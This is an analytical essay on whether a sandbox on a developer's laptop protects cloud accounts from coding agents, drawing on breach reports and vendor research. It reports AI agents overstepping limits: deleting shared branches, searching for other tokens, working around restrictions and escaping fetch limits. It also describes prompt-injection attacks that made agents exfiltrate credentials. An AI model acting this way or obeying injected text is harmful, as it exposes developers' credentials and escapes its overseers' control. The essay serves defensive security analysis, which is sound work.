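# Treating a developer's local machine as a bastion host for AI agents: when the assumption holds and when it fails

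## What a bastion host is, and how a developer's laptop comes to be used as one

A bastion host is a computer at the entrance to a protected network, strengthened against attack because outside attackers will reach it first. Network administrators have built such machines since at least the 1980s, and the name came into use in the early 1990s. Today a software developer's laptop often holds a similar position, though nobody planned it. One person can use the keys stored on it to change servers, code repositories and whole cloud accounts.

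Many developers now also use that laptop to run coding agents, programs that use a language model to read files and run commands to finish a programming task. A common precaution is a sandbox, which limits what the agent can access on the laptop. This can lead developers to assume that the cloud is safe too, as if the laptop were a bastion host. "Laptop as bastion" describes this practice and is not an official term or an established standard. But the original bastion hosts had to meet certain requirements, which are useful for judging whether a laptop can serve as one.

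### From the castle wall to the jump server

*Thinking About Firewalls*, Marcus Ranum's conference paper of April 1993, defines a bastion host as a computer that a firewall's administrator has identified as "a critical strong point in the network's security". A firewall controls traffic between a private network and the internet. The name comes from the bastions of a medieval castle, the most heavily fortified parts, which overlooked the critical areas of defence. Ranum wrote that bastion hosts generally get extra attention to their security, and may undergo regular audits and run modified software.

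The term is probably not much older than that paper. *Terminology for firewalls* (Ranum, 1992), which proposed a shared vocabulary on Usenet in July 1992, listed "screening router" and "simple gateway" but not "bastion". Two years later, *A Toolkit and Methods for Internet Firewalls* (Ranum and Avolio, 1994) credited the word to a November 1992 paper by Ranum. The date of 1990 sometimes given for the term therefore looks too early.

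*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a bastion host as a strongly protected computer that is the only one, or one of only a few, that outside networks can reach directly. Very strong protection is then needed only for the few machines that outsiders can attack directly, which is easier and cheaper than giving it to every machine. Digital Equipment Corporation's internal network had more than 30,000 machines, and Ranum (1992) argued in *A Network Firewall* that it was not reasonable to assume all of them were secure.

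Ranum described the effect as a smaller "zone of risk", meaning the set of machines that an outsider can attack. A good firewall shrinks this zone from the whole network to the bastion and perhaps a few other machines. If an intruder gets a login on the bastion, the zone grows again to include everything behind it. Avolio (1994), in *Network Security*, concluded that a single point of defence will also be the main point of attack.

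Most of the old advice follows from this, and the most insistent advice is about users. Ranum held that a gateway's security is "seriously weakened" if people can log in to it, since one weak password is enough to expose the entire private network. Ordinary user accounts also make an intruder harder to spot, because without them any login would be noteworthy. Digital had found that users choose guessable passwords, reuse them everywhere, and keep files that contain more passwords. Ranum wrote that an administrator who tries to foresee every such mistake "will quickly get bogged down". Avolio's version of the rule is that a bastion host typically has few or no user accounts.

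Software was also kept to a minimum. The standard configuration that Ranum and Avolio described offered four services (mail, file transfer, news and remote terminal sessions), and they reviewed each one separately. They placed a 700-line substitute, short enough for a person to read and check, in front of the usual mail program, which had 20,000 lines of code. Digital's gateways copied their logs to two machines on the internal network, and the company archived them for over a year. Avolio explained that the copy should be stored elsewhere because an intruder who breaks into the firewall can erase a log stored on it.

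These early bastions mostly handled connections from strangers. O'Reilly's *Bastion Hosts*, a chapter from a handbook on firewalls, compares them to the lobby of a building, where anyone may walk in and ask for something but not everyone may go upstairs. A later relative, the jump server or jump box, serves an organisation's own administrators. Microsoft's *Use jump servers* defines it as a hardened server that administrators use to reach and manage devices in a different security zone, and it can be the single point of contact for that work. It usually holds no sensitive data, but it keeps the administrators' credentials in memory while they work, and this alone makes it a target. Microsoft expects administrators to connect to it from a separate computer reserved for administration, and advises organisations to block remote administration tools on general-purpose machines.

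A developer's laptop is more like a jump server than a bastion host that accepts connections from the public. Its owner works on it and uses it to reach other systems, and strangers do not normally connect to it.

### What lies on a developer's laptop

A credential is any secret that proves identity to a service, such as a key file, a password or a token. Developers collect credentials as they work, because their tools save them to disk or keep them in memory to avoid asking for a password with every command. A typical collection looks like this.

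| On the laptop | What it opens |
|---|---|
| SSH keys and configuration | Servers that accept the key. SSH (Secure Shell) is the usual way to log in to a distant computer and run commands there; the configuration file lists names and addresses |
| Cloud profiles and session tokens | The cloud account, with the developer's permissions. A session token is a temporary credential that works for whoever holds it until it expires |
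| Repository and package tokens | Source code, and in many cases the right to change it or publish new versions |
| Cluster configuration files | The control interface of a cluster, a group of servers that run programs together |
| Browser sessions | Websites where the developer is already logged in, often including the cloud provider's administration pages |
| VPN routes | Internal systems that have no address on the public internet |

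A blog post by Superconductor, a vendor in this field, gives much the same list and notes that such access can remain on a laptop for years. *The Laptop Is the Wrong Place to Run Coding Agents*, by engineers at the photo-editing company Photoroom, adds the shell history, a record of past commands that may contain secrets. There is little to dispute in the list, which any developer can check in a few minutes, although a vendor has an interest in making laptops sound dangerous.

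Some items are open connections rather than files. Duke University's *Access via AI Agents*, a guide for users of the university's computing cluster, recommends that successive commands share one SSH connection, which stays open for thirty minutes after the last command. During that time, anyone who can reach the connection on the laptop can start new sessions through it without a credential. The guide therefore tells users to make the folder that contains it accessible only to themselves. This helps protect the connection from other people with accounts on the same computer, but not from a program that the user starts, since that program normally runs with the user's own rights.

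The laptop works as a gateway in the sense that administrative access to valuable systems passes through it. But no administrator has identified it as a strong point, so it lacks the precautions that follow from that recognition. It runs a browser, a mail program and a large, changing set of development tools, whereas the bastion of 1994 ran four reviewed services.

The laptop seems to meet one criterion for a bastion host, because it usually has a single user. I don't think that counts for much, and I suspect it wouldn't by the standards of the old manuals either.

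Ranum objected to what people do with accounts rather than to the number of accounts itself, and keeping saved passwords in a home directory is the kind of habit Digital wanted to keep off its gateways. A login to the laptop also no longer signals a possible intrusion, since the owner logs in every morning.

### Coding agents, sandboxes and prompt injection

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file by itself. Willison's *How coding agents work* describes a coding agent as software that wraps such a model and offers it "tools", functions that the software runs at the model's request. The most powerful tool runs any command a person could type into a terminal.

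The program that connects the two is the agent loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The loop assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and the developer's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a request for an action, for example to list the files in a folder.
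4. If the model asked for an action, the loop carries it out, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back.
5. This repeats until the model replies without asking for anything more.

A single request from the developer can set off hundreds of actions in this way.

The model usually runs on the provider's servers, and the loop reaches it over the internet. In a local installation, the loop and the commands run on the laptop, with the developer's own rights unless something restricts them. The model has no direct access to the laptop, so any hard limit, including one on access to credentials, has to apply to the loop or to the commands. Whatever a command prints becomes part of the next prompt, so if the agent displays a key file, the loop sends the key to the model's provider.

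Coding agents need such access because they are of limited use if they cannot read files, run commands or use the network, as Anthropic, the maker of the agent Claude Code, concedes in *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic therefore restricts the agent's surroundings with a sandbox, which is an enforced limit on the files, processes and network addresses that a program can reach. The operating system or a similar mechanism blocks forbidden access whatever the model requests, whereas training and instructions shape only what the model tends to do. Anthropic prefers the enforced limit because a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an over-inventive model or an attacker.

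The attacker's characteristic method is prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and wrongly obey it as an instruction. This works because the loop gives the model the developer's request and the contents of a stranger's file as parts of one long text. Bolin describes how labels in that text rank material by the weight the model should give it, but these labels only guide the model and can't prevent it from obeying the wrong text. Anthropic gives the example of a README, the introductory file of a software project, that an attacker has filled with instructions. The agent can fetch it through a connector that has passed every malware check, because the danger is in the file's wording and there is no malicious program to find.

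### Where the agent runs

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code has the same loop, tools and capabilities everywhere, but where the code executes varies. This difference matters a good deal for the safety of a cloud account, and "running an agent on my laptop" can describe quite different arrangements.

In the simplest setup, the agent's loop and its commands both run on the laptop. The agent edits a local copy of the code. When it needs something from the cloud, it calls the same command-line tools as the developer, and those tools use the saved credentials without prompting.

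An agent can also run on the laptop and do its work on a server over SSH. Purdue University's research computing centre (RCAC) recommends this setup to most of its users in *Local, Targeting the Cluster*. For most of the agents it supports, a small bridge program on the laptop takes the agent's requests and runs them on the cluster with the user's existing SSH keys. As the centre points out in the setup's favour, nobody has to create new credentials or install anything on the cluster, and the agent can do exactly what the user can do and no more. The setup also means that the cluster receives ordinary SSH commands, and nothing in the login distinguishes the agent from the user.

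A sandbox on the laptop can stop the agent from opening the connection, but once a command reaches the server, the laptop's limits on files and processes no longer apply to it. Codex's sandbox also doesn't cover the bridge, which is an MCP server (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common format for attaching tools to agents). As Bolin notes, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. MCP servers have to supply their own restrictions.

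Finally, the agent can run elsewhere, and the developer can use the laptop just to access it. A cloud session of Claude Code keeps going after the developer closes the laptop because it runs on infrastructure managed by Anthropic, which is the default, or by the customer's organisation. The developer has to give the session its own access to the code repositories, which at least makes granting that access a visible, separate decision.

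How much this separates the laptop from the work depends on the connection. In the set-up described in OpenAI's *Remote connections*, Codex reads files and runs commands on a remote host, while the developer follows along in an application on the laptop. But the application starts the remote part over SSH, using a key on the laptop that an intruder there could also use. Claude Code's Remote Control looks similar because it lets a developer steer a session from a phone or browser, but Anthropic says the session still runs on the developer's machine, next to everything in the table above.

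### The argument in four premises

The belief that a sandbox on the laptop protects the cloud is seldom written out. Spelled out as an argument, it needs something like the following:

1. The laptop is as trustworthy as the systems it controls.
2. Actions that come from the laptop express the developer's wishes.
3. The sandbox separates the agent from the credentials on the laptop.
4. Whatever still gets through is limited and traceable.

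Therefore, if the developer sandboxes the agent on the laptop, the cloud is safe.

A fair reading of "safe" here is that the agent adds no serious danger to the cloud account and that the account was already managed reasonably well. It cannot mean free of all risk, since no bastion host ever was.

The premise that the laptop is trustworthy does not depend on agents. A malicious browser extension or a poisoned software package can go after the same credentials, and a sandbox around the agent does not stop either one. Whether to trust the laptop was already a question before anyone installed Codex or Claude Code, which is perhaps why it is easy to skip.

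Premises 2 and 3 depend on each other. If the sandbox kept every credential and open connection away from the agent, a deceived agent could do little to the cloud directly, and whose instructions it followed would matter less. But developers often want the agent to do something in the cloud, such as read a log or restart a service, which requires access. Each such permission deliberately weakens the separation and relies more on the assumption that the agent does what the developer meant. Purdue offers the reassurance that the agent gets only the access its user already has. The credentials allow no more than before, but instead of the user, a model that reads text written by strangers now chooses each command.

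The last premise is the fallback, that any damage will be both limited and recorded. Either part can fail without the other, since damage may be small but unrecorded, or fully recorded but enormous. Ranum ranked the outcomes for a firewall by the same two criteria. The best was an attack that the firewall detects and reports while it fails, and the worst was a complete compromise that leaves no trace of how it happened.

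## Is the laptop as trustworthy as the systems it controls?

The first premise is that the laptop is as trustworthy as the cloud accounts, repositories and servers it controls. A British government agency and Microsoft have both published rules about which computers are fit for administering other systems. An ordinary developer's laptop fails both sets of rules if it controls anything valuable.

### Administration from a less trusted device

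*Security architecture anti-patterns*, published by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2019, describes six common mistakes in system design. The first is "browse-up", which means administering a system from a device that is less trusted than the system. Trust here means confidence in a device's integrity, or roughly that nobody has tampered with it. Someone who controls an administrator's computer may already have changed whatever the administrator manages, so any doubt about the computer also applies to the system.

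The NCSC gives three signs of browse-up:

- An administrator uses a remote desktop or a remote command line from a device that belongs to a less trusted system.
- An outside company connects in this way to provide support, and its device deserves less confidence than the system it reaches.
- An administrator works in the same "processing context" in which they browse the web or read external email. The NCSC counts any device that does either as untrusted.

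The rule about web and email alone disqualifies most developers' laptops. A person can still comply by moving the risky activities into a separate virtual machine or onto a remote computer, an approach the NCSC calls "browse-down". A coding agent makes compliance harder because the text it reads can bring outside material into the administrator's working context, even if the administrator never opens a browser there.

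Putting a real bastion host between the laptop and the cloud does not add trust, according to the NCSC, which calls the belief that it does a common misconception. An intruder on the laptop may have stolen the credentials for the bastion. A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, does not solve the problem because the intruder can take over the connection after the developer has logged in, which is called session hijacking. Once the bastion has accepted the password and the code, malware on the laptop sends its own commands through the open connection. The NCSC points out that criminals hijack online banking sessions in the same way.

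The bastion still lets the organisation monitor what administrators do, and it means that only one protocol needs to be open to the outside. Both help with the fourth premise, that damage is limited and traceable, but neither makes the laptop more trustworthy. The bastion hosts of the 1990s screened strangers, and that screening doesn't stop a hijacked session because the session belongs to someone the bastion is supposed to let in.

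### The clean source principle

Microsoft's rule is more general. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* calls it the clean source principle: everything that a system's security depends on must be at least as trustworthy as the system. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anything that controls a system is one of its security dependencies.
2. An attacker who controls one of those dependencies can control the system.
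3. A system is therefore no more secure than the least secure thing that controls it.

Suppose trust comes in levels from 1 to 3. If a level 1 laptop controls a level 3 cloud account, an attacker can take over the account by defeating only level 1 protection. The same applies along a chain, since whatever controls the laptop also controls the account. Microsoft notes that most large organisations have many thousands of these control relationships, some of which loop back on each other.

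The inference looks sound, but it depends heavily on what "control" means. Laptops range from those with an administrator's credentials, which control the cloud account, to those that can only read one log file, which don't control it in any serious sense. Most developers' laptops are somewhere in between, so the principle applies to whatever the credentials on the laptop can change, which may be much less than the whole account.

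Microsoft also makes an exception and accepts unmanaged personal devices for ordinary business systems, because those systems have a low relative value and most organisations can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. By the same reasoning, a laptop may be good enough for a test account with nothing valuable in it. Microsoft does not extend the exception to its two higher levels, "specialized" and "privileged". Owners of those systems may accept the risk of a weaker device, but Microsoft recommends against it.

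Devices have levels too. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* puts "general developers" in the lowest level, "enterprise", with home users and small businesses. Users at this level can install their own applications and visit any website. The highest level is the privileged access workstation, a computer reserved for sensitive administration. It has no email or general web browsing, and it allows only approved applications and listed web addresses. Its user can still open the cloud provider's administration pages, but needs a separate computer and account for everything else. Microsoft concedes that this is inconvenient.

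Some vendors of access-management products argue that their controls can make up for a weak device. Their products store and change administrators' passwords, grant rights for a limited time, and record what administrators do. Microsoft's *Privileged access* replies that an attacker who controls the workstation can use the administrator's rights while the administrator is logged on, and can often steal the credentials for later use.

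Microsoft bases its view on incidents it has investigated, but gives no figures. It sells both device-management tools and an access-management product, so it has a commercial interest on both sides. Its reply is still convincing, because a product that grants a developer one hour of access cannot reliably identify who is using the laptop during that hour. The time limit reduces the possible damage, which supports the fourth premise but not the first.

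### The Safe{Wallet} and Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about 400,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, worth roughly $1.5 billion, from a wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. At least three people at Bybit had to approve each transfer from the wallet, which they did through the website of another company, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers had altered that website so that the signers approved a different transaction from the one they saw. Two outside firms hired by Bybit found no sign of a break-in on its own systems.

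The attackers had started with the laptop of one Safe developer, whom the investigators call Developer1. The security software company Elastic later reconstructed the attack in a laboratory. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* gives a timeline of what investigators reported and separately lists what Elastic had to assume or did not know.

| Date in 2025 | What investigators reported | What Elastic assumed or did not know |
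|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Developer1's Mac ran a malicious application from the downloads folder | How the attackers persuaded the developer to run it, and exactly which malware followed |
| 5 February | The attackers entered Safe's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS) with Developer1's live session tokens. They tried to register their own device for multi-factor login and failed | How the developer obtained and stored the tokens, and what permissions the developer had |
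| 5–17 February | The attackers explored the AWS account | Which tools and commands they used |
| 17 February | Traffic passed between the AWS account and the attackers' own systems | Whether and how they had gained a lasting foothold inside the account |
| 19 February | An archived copy of Safe's website contained malicious code | Whether they rebuilt the site or changed a single file |
| 21 February | The theft took place, and a new archived copy no longer contained the code | Elastic ended its reconstruction before this step |

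Elastic also presents the attack as a continuous narrative in which the attackers download the website's code, study it for nearly two weeks and overwrite one file in cloud storage. A laboratory reconstruction can show that this route is possible, but not that the attackers took it. Some gaps may never be filled, because the attackers deleted their malware and the laptop's command history. Even the date of the change to the website differs between reports. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* gives 17 February, while The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* gives 19 February, the date of the archived copy.

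In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, Safe described Developer1 as one of very few employees with this higher level of access. Safe also had other people check changes to its product, so it is unclear how the malicious code got through. When asked, Safe's chief product officer said only that the attackers had skilfully got around the precautions, according to heise online. If the attackers overwrote a file in storage, as Elastic supposes, a review of the source code would not have caught the change. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the source code, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

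In the Bybit theft, the laptop controlled the AWS account, the account controlled the website, and the website controlled what Bybit's signers saw when they released the money. A wallet worth $1.5 billion therefore depended on a laptop at another company, where someone had opened what looked like a stock-trading simulator. The laptop was not the only weakness. Bybit's chief executive, who authorised the transaction himself, said Bybit should never have used the Safe wallet for such large sums. The signers might also have caught the fraud if they had checked the transaction without relying on the website.

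The published findings do not mention a coding agent, and a sandbox around one would not have stopped an application that the developer started.

### LastPass and CircleCI

In *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions*, LastPass chief executive Toubba (2023) described two linked break-ins at the password manager company in 2022. Attackers first compromised a software engineer's company laptop. From there they entered a cloud development environment and copied 14 of 200 source code repositories and some internal secrets. They used what they had learned to target a senior engineer with access to the company's cloud backups, installing malware through a flaw in third-party software. The backups contained customer records and copies of all customers' password vaults, with most of the vaults' sensitive contents encrypted.

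CircleCI builds and tests software for other companies, so it stores many of their credentials. According to its incident report, malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022 and the antivirus software missed it. The malware stole a browser cookie for a session in which the engineer had already passed two-factor login, which let the attackers impersonate the engineer remotely. Because the engineer's job included generating access tokens for production systems, the attackers could reach some of those systems too. On 22 December they copied customers' keys and tokens. CircleCI had encrypted this data, but the attackers also took encryption keys from a running program. A week later, a customer noticed suspicious activity and alerted the company.

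Companies publish reports like these after serious damage, so the three cases cannot show how often attackers take over a developer's laptop. They do show that attackers can get from a laptop into the cloud at companies whose business is security or software. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes another such attack since then, in which North Korean attackers exploited a connection between personal and corporate systems to get into the cloud and stole millions in cryptocurrency. Google Cloud attributes the theft to UNC4899, a group that investigators also blame for the Safe theft.

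### Whether the usual protections restore the premise

Many companies protect their developers' laptops with measures such as multi-factor login, sessions that expire after a few hours, monitoring software and central management. One could argue that a laptop with all these protections is trustworthy enough. The Safe theft is a useful test of this claim because Safe already had multi-factor login and expiring sessions.

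Multi-factor login gave some protection. The attackers tried and failed to register their own device for the second factor, which could have let them keep their access without the developer's laptop. Elastic attributes the failure to a restriction that AWS places on temporary session tokens. But AWS issues these tokens after the login check, so a thief who copies one doesn't have to pass the check. A stronger second factor, such as a hardware key, would not have closed this gap.

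Much the same happened at LastPass. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated both break-ins. Its *Penalty Notice* (2025) describes how the attackers got into the development environment by relying on the software developer's successful login. Later they bypassed the senior engineer's second factor with a stolen cookie that marked a device as trusted.

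After its own break-in, CircleCI added more authentication steps for employees with access to production, which should help even if someone steals a session. A similar check before any change to Safe's website might have stopped the attackers, or only delayed them, since malware on the laptop could have waited until the developer passed the check.

Shorter sessions would probably have done little to limit the attackers' access. Safe required a new multi-factor login every 12 hours, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*, yet the attackers were active for about two weeks. They had to keep to the developer's working hours, probably because they could take a new token only after the developer logged in. If malware stays on a laptop for time D and each token lasts for time T, stolen tokens give the attacker access for at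 most D + T. If D is 14 days, cutting T from 12 hours to one hour reduces the maximum from 14.5 days to just over 14.

Short sessions are much more useful if only a token leaks, or if the company quickly finds and cleans the infected laptop. They are less useful once an attacker can keep access to the cloud account without the tokens. The traffic of 17 February suggests this may have happened at Safe.

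Monitoring software on the laptop, which alerts a security team to suspicious behaviour, might have made the biggest difference. The theft came 17 days after the attackers compromised the Mac, so even a fairly slow response could have prevented it. But an alert was far from certain. Elastic also tested a version of the malicious application that ran in Docker, a common tool for running software in partly isolated environments called containers. On a Mac, the usual monitoring tools cannot detect what happens inside a container. They detect only that Docker, a program the developer trusts, is opening files such as SSH keys and AWS credentials, which often happens in normal development work. Elastic sells monitoring software, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness, although it also offers additional products to address it.

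The cloud account contained clearer clues. The attackers' requests came from a commercial VPN service's addresses and carried a label for Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing, whereas Developer1 worked on a Mac. But the intrusion went undetected until the theft, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. At LastPass, AWS raised alerts during both break-ins. The ICO found that the second time, the security team didn't hear of the alerts for 18 days because of confusion about who should respond, and by then the attackers had copied the backups. Better cloud monitoring could well have limited the damage in both cases, but it would not have made the laptops more trustworthy.

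As for central management, Safe would not say whether Developer1's laptop was a private or company device. Company ownership would not have guaranteed its security, since the first laptop compromised at LastPass belonged to the company. The second computer was the engineer's own desktop, where the attackers got in through a home media server. The ICO fined LastPass £1.2 million, partly because the company let senior employees open their business password vaults on personal devices. The ICO accepted that company devices would have significantly reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

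How strictly the company manages the device probably matters more than who owns it. Microsoft's enterprise level would have let Developer1 run the simulator, because it lets users run any application. A device limited to approved applications might have blocked it. But the malicious program was written in Python and came as a Docker project, and a developer's approved list would probably include both. Python and Docker run whatever code the developer gives them. A privileged access workstation would very likely have kept the simulator out, since its user cannot download files from arbitrary websites. But developers need to fetch and try unfamiliar code, so Developer1 would have needed a second computer for programming, and a coding agent would have had to run on that one.

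## Does every action from the laptop express the developer's wishes?

The second premise, that actions from the laptop express the developer's wishes, can fail even without malware, which played a part in the break-ins at Safe, LastPass and CircleCI. A coding agent is a legitimate program that the developer installed and started, but it may do something the developer never wanted. The cloud provider cannot detect this because it checks only that the credential is valid and permits the action.

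### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

On an ordinary computer, a program can use every permission of the person who started it, without naming the one it relies on. This is called ambient authority. It spares people from granting permissions one at a time, and it does little harm when each program does one predictable job. An agent does many unpredictable jobs, and it has the developer's full permissions because it has no account of its own, as Heaton (2026) points out in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*.

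Ambient authority becomes dangerous when a program takes directions from someone with fewer permissions than it has. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case involving a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory. Its programmers had changed it to record which language features customers used, in a statistics file in the same directory.
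2. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.
3. Customers could also tell the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output.
4. One customer supplied the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the system directory too.
5. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there. It could, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

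The compiler had authority from both the customer and its own licence. Its programmers meant it to use the licence only for statistics, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file.

Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. Tymshare could not bar the compiler from writing in other directories, because customers had good reasons to want output there. Blocking only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added a way for the compiler to specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer had no permission for the billing file, and so would have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

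The example carries over to a coding agent quite closely.

| At Tymshare | On a developer's laptop |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The coding agent |
| The licence to write in the system directory | The developer's saved credentials |
| The customer who supplied a file name | Anyone whose text the agent reads |
| The billing file | Whatever the credentials can read or change |

*Confused Deputy*, a University of Texas lecture on the Tymshare compiler case, blames "too much ambient authority". An agent has much more, since the compiler's licence covered only one directory. Customers could direct the compiler only through fixed inputs, such as the file name, whereas a prompt injection can be in any text the agent reads. Tymshare's repair would also be hard to copy, because it requires the program to know whom it is acting for at each step, and a model open to prompt injection cannot reliably work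 that out.

### Text from outsiders

In June 2026, Tenet Security disclosed an attack that used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, explains that outsiders can submit false reports to Sentry, and that an agent reads these reports when a developer asks it to fix the latest errors. In Tenet's tests, agents followed instructions in the false reports and ran the attacker's code with the developer's full privileges. Tenet reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The agents complied even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

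Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in alarming results. But the high rate is easy to understand. The developer wanted the agent to act on the error reports, and the false reports imitated Sentry's own repair advice, so following the attacker's instructions looked like part of the task.

Heaton describes another case in which researchers at Adversa AI asked GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, to read a web page containing hidden instructions. The agent was running in a mode that does not ask for approval before acting. Within 28 seconds, it had sent the researchers' server the contents of a file of a kind that often holds production passwords. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. With automatic model selection, the user does not see which model handles the session.

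GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability because the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. That may be a fair way to assign responsibility, but the agent's action still didn't express the user's wishes. The user asked it to read a page, and someone else got it to send away a password file.

### A deceived developer

Sometimes the developer unknowingly gives the agent the harmful instruction. In a February 2026 internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee what looked like a colleague's request to paste an included prompt into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials file and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

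The result shows how reliably Claude followed this particular prompt, but not how many employees would paste such a prompt, because the exercise, as Anthropic describes it, involved only one person.

Anthropic's safeguards in the model rely heavily on the user's intent, which normally helps them catch attacks. If a stranger's README contains an instruction to send away a key, a program can flag the action because it doesn't match the user's request. In the exercise, the user's own message contained the request to send the file, so the action matched. The employee had been deceived earlier, by email, where no check on the agent could detect it. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, and concludes that only limits on access to files and network addresses would have stopped the attack.

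Staff later shared the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone noticed that some internal agents read Slack. The prompt had previously required deceiving an employee, but now an agent might pick it up on its own. The team added a marker to the discussion so that it would notice if one did.

Anthropic has since added a rule that does not depend on the user's intent. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the actions Claude Code is about to take and sorts them into safe and dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier should never approve sending secrets to an outside address, even at the user's request. If the rule works as intended, it would block the February prompt. But the developer can still bypass it by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand, and a persuasive email could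 ask for that too.

### The agent's own initiative

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites incidents from an internal company log. In one, Claude deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction. In another, it uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve of. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for example by assuming a shared resource is a test copy.

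One agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens that might work. Ambient authority makes this easy, because a token the developer saved for one job is available for every other job. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a similar case, in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords.

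Similar behaviour has affected other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of case:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
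- It used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known case, from 18 July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police website, it filled in a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

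Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal impact, but how common they are is hard to say. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company investigated itself and published neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed. The review was also still under way, and Anthropic had switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour.

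An evaluation differs from work on a developer's laptop, and the difference may matter. In September, Anthropic had assessed more serious incidents, in which Claude took offensive action against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The police tip was much milder, but it happened without any such instruction. The assessment also found that Claude had pursued no aim other than solving the exercises it was given, and that in some cases it had tried to stop. An agent can therefore pursue only the goal it was given and still choose means that nobody wanted.

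### Human approval

One common reply is that the developer approves each risky action before it happens. Claude Code originally asked permission to change files, run commands or use the network. If a person reads and accepts a request, the action seems to express that person's wishes.

But Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and gave each one less attention as they saw more of them, which it calls approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that the approval rate had reached 97% by August 2026.

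A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive developer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of individual requests, which is stronger evidence of carelessness, though a plan also offers more to disagree with.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, so we can calculate how often both or neither did.

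| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands. If the testers had checked everything it allowed, 110 would still have got through, so their approval would have added almost no protection.

The testers were working in a test environment, where a wrong answer had no consequences. Developers might look harder at a command aimed at their own production database. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. They rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic estimates that developers may face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day.

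Many developers avoid permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and almost half of active command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Some of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

Even a developer who reads every request before approving it has to judge it by what it appears to do. The employee in the February exercise believed the pasted steps were routine and might well have approved each one.

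### Better models and automatic review

The other reply is that newer models make these failures rare. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can learn from earlier failures, the success rate was around 5–6%.

If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 would be:

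1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5%

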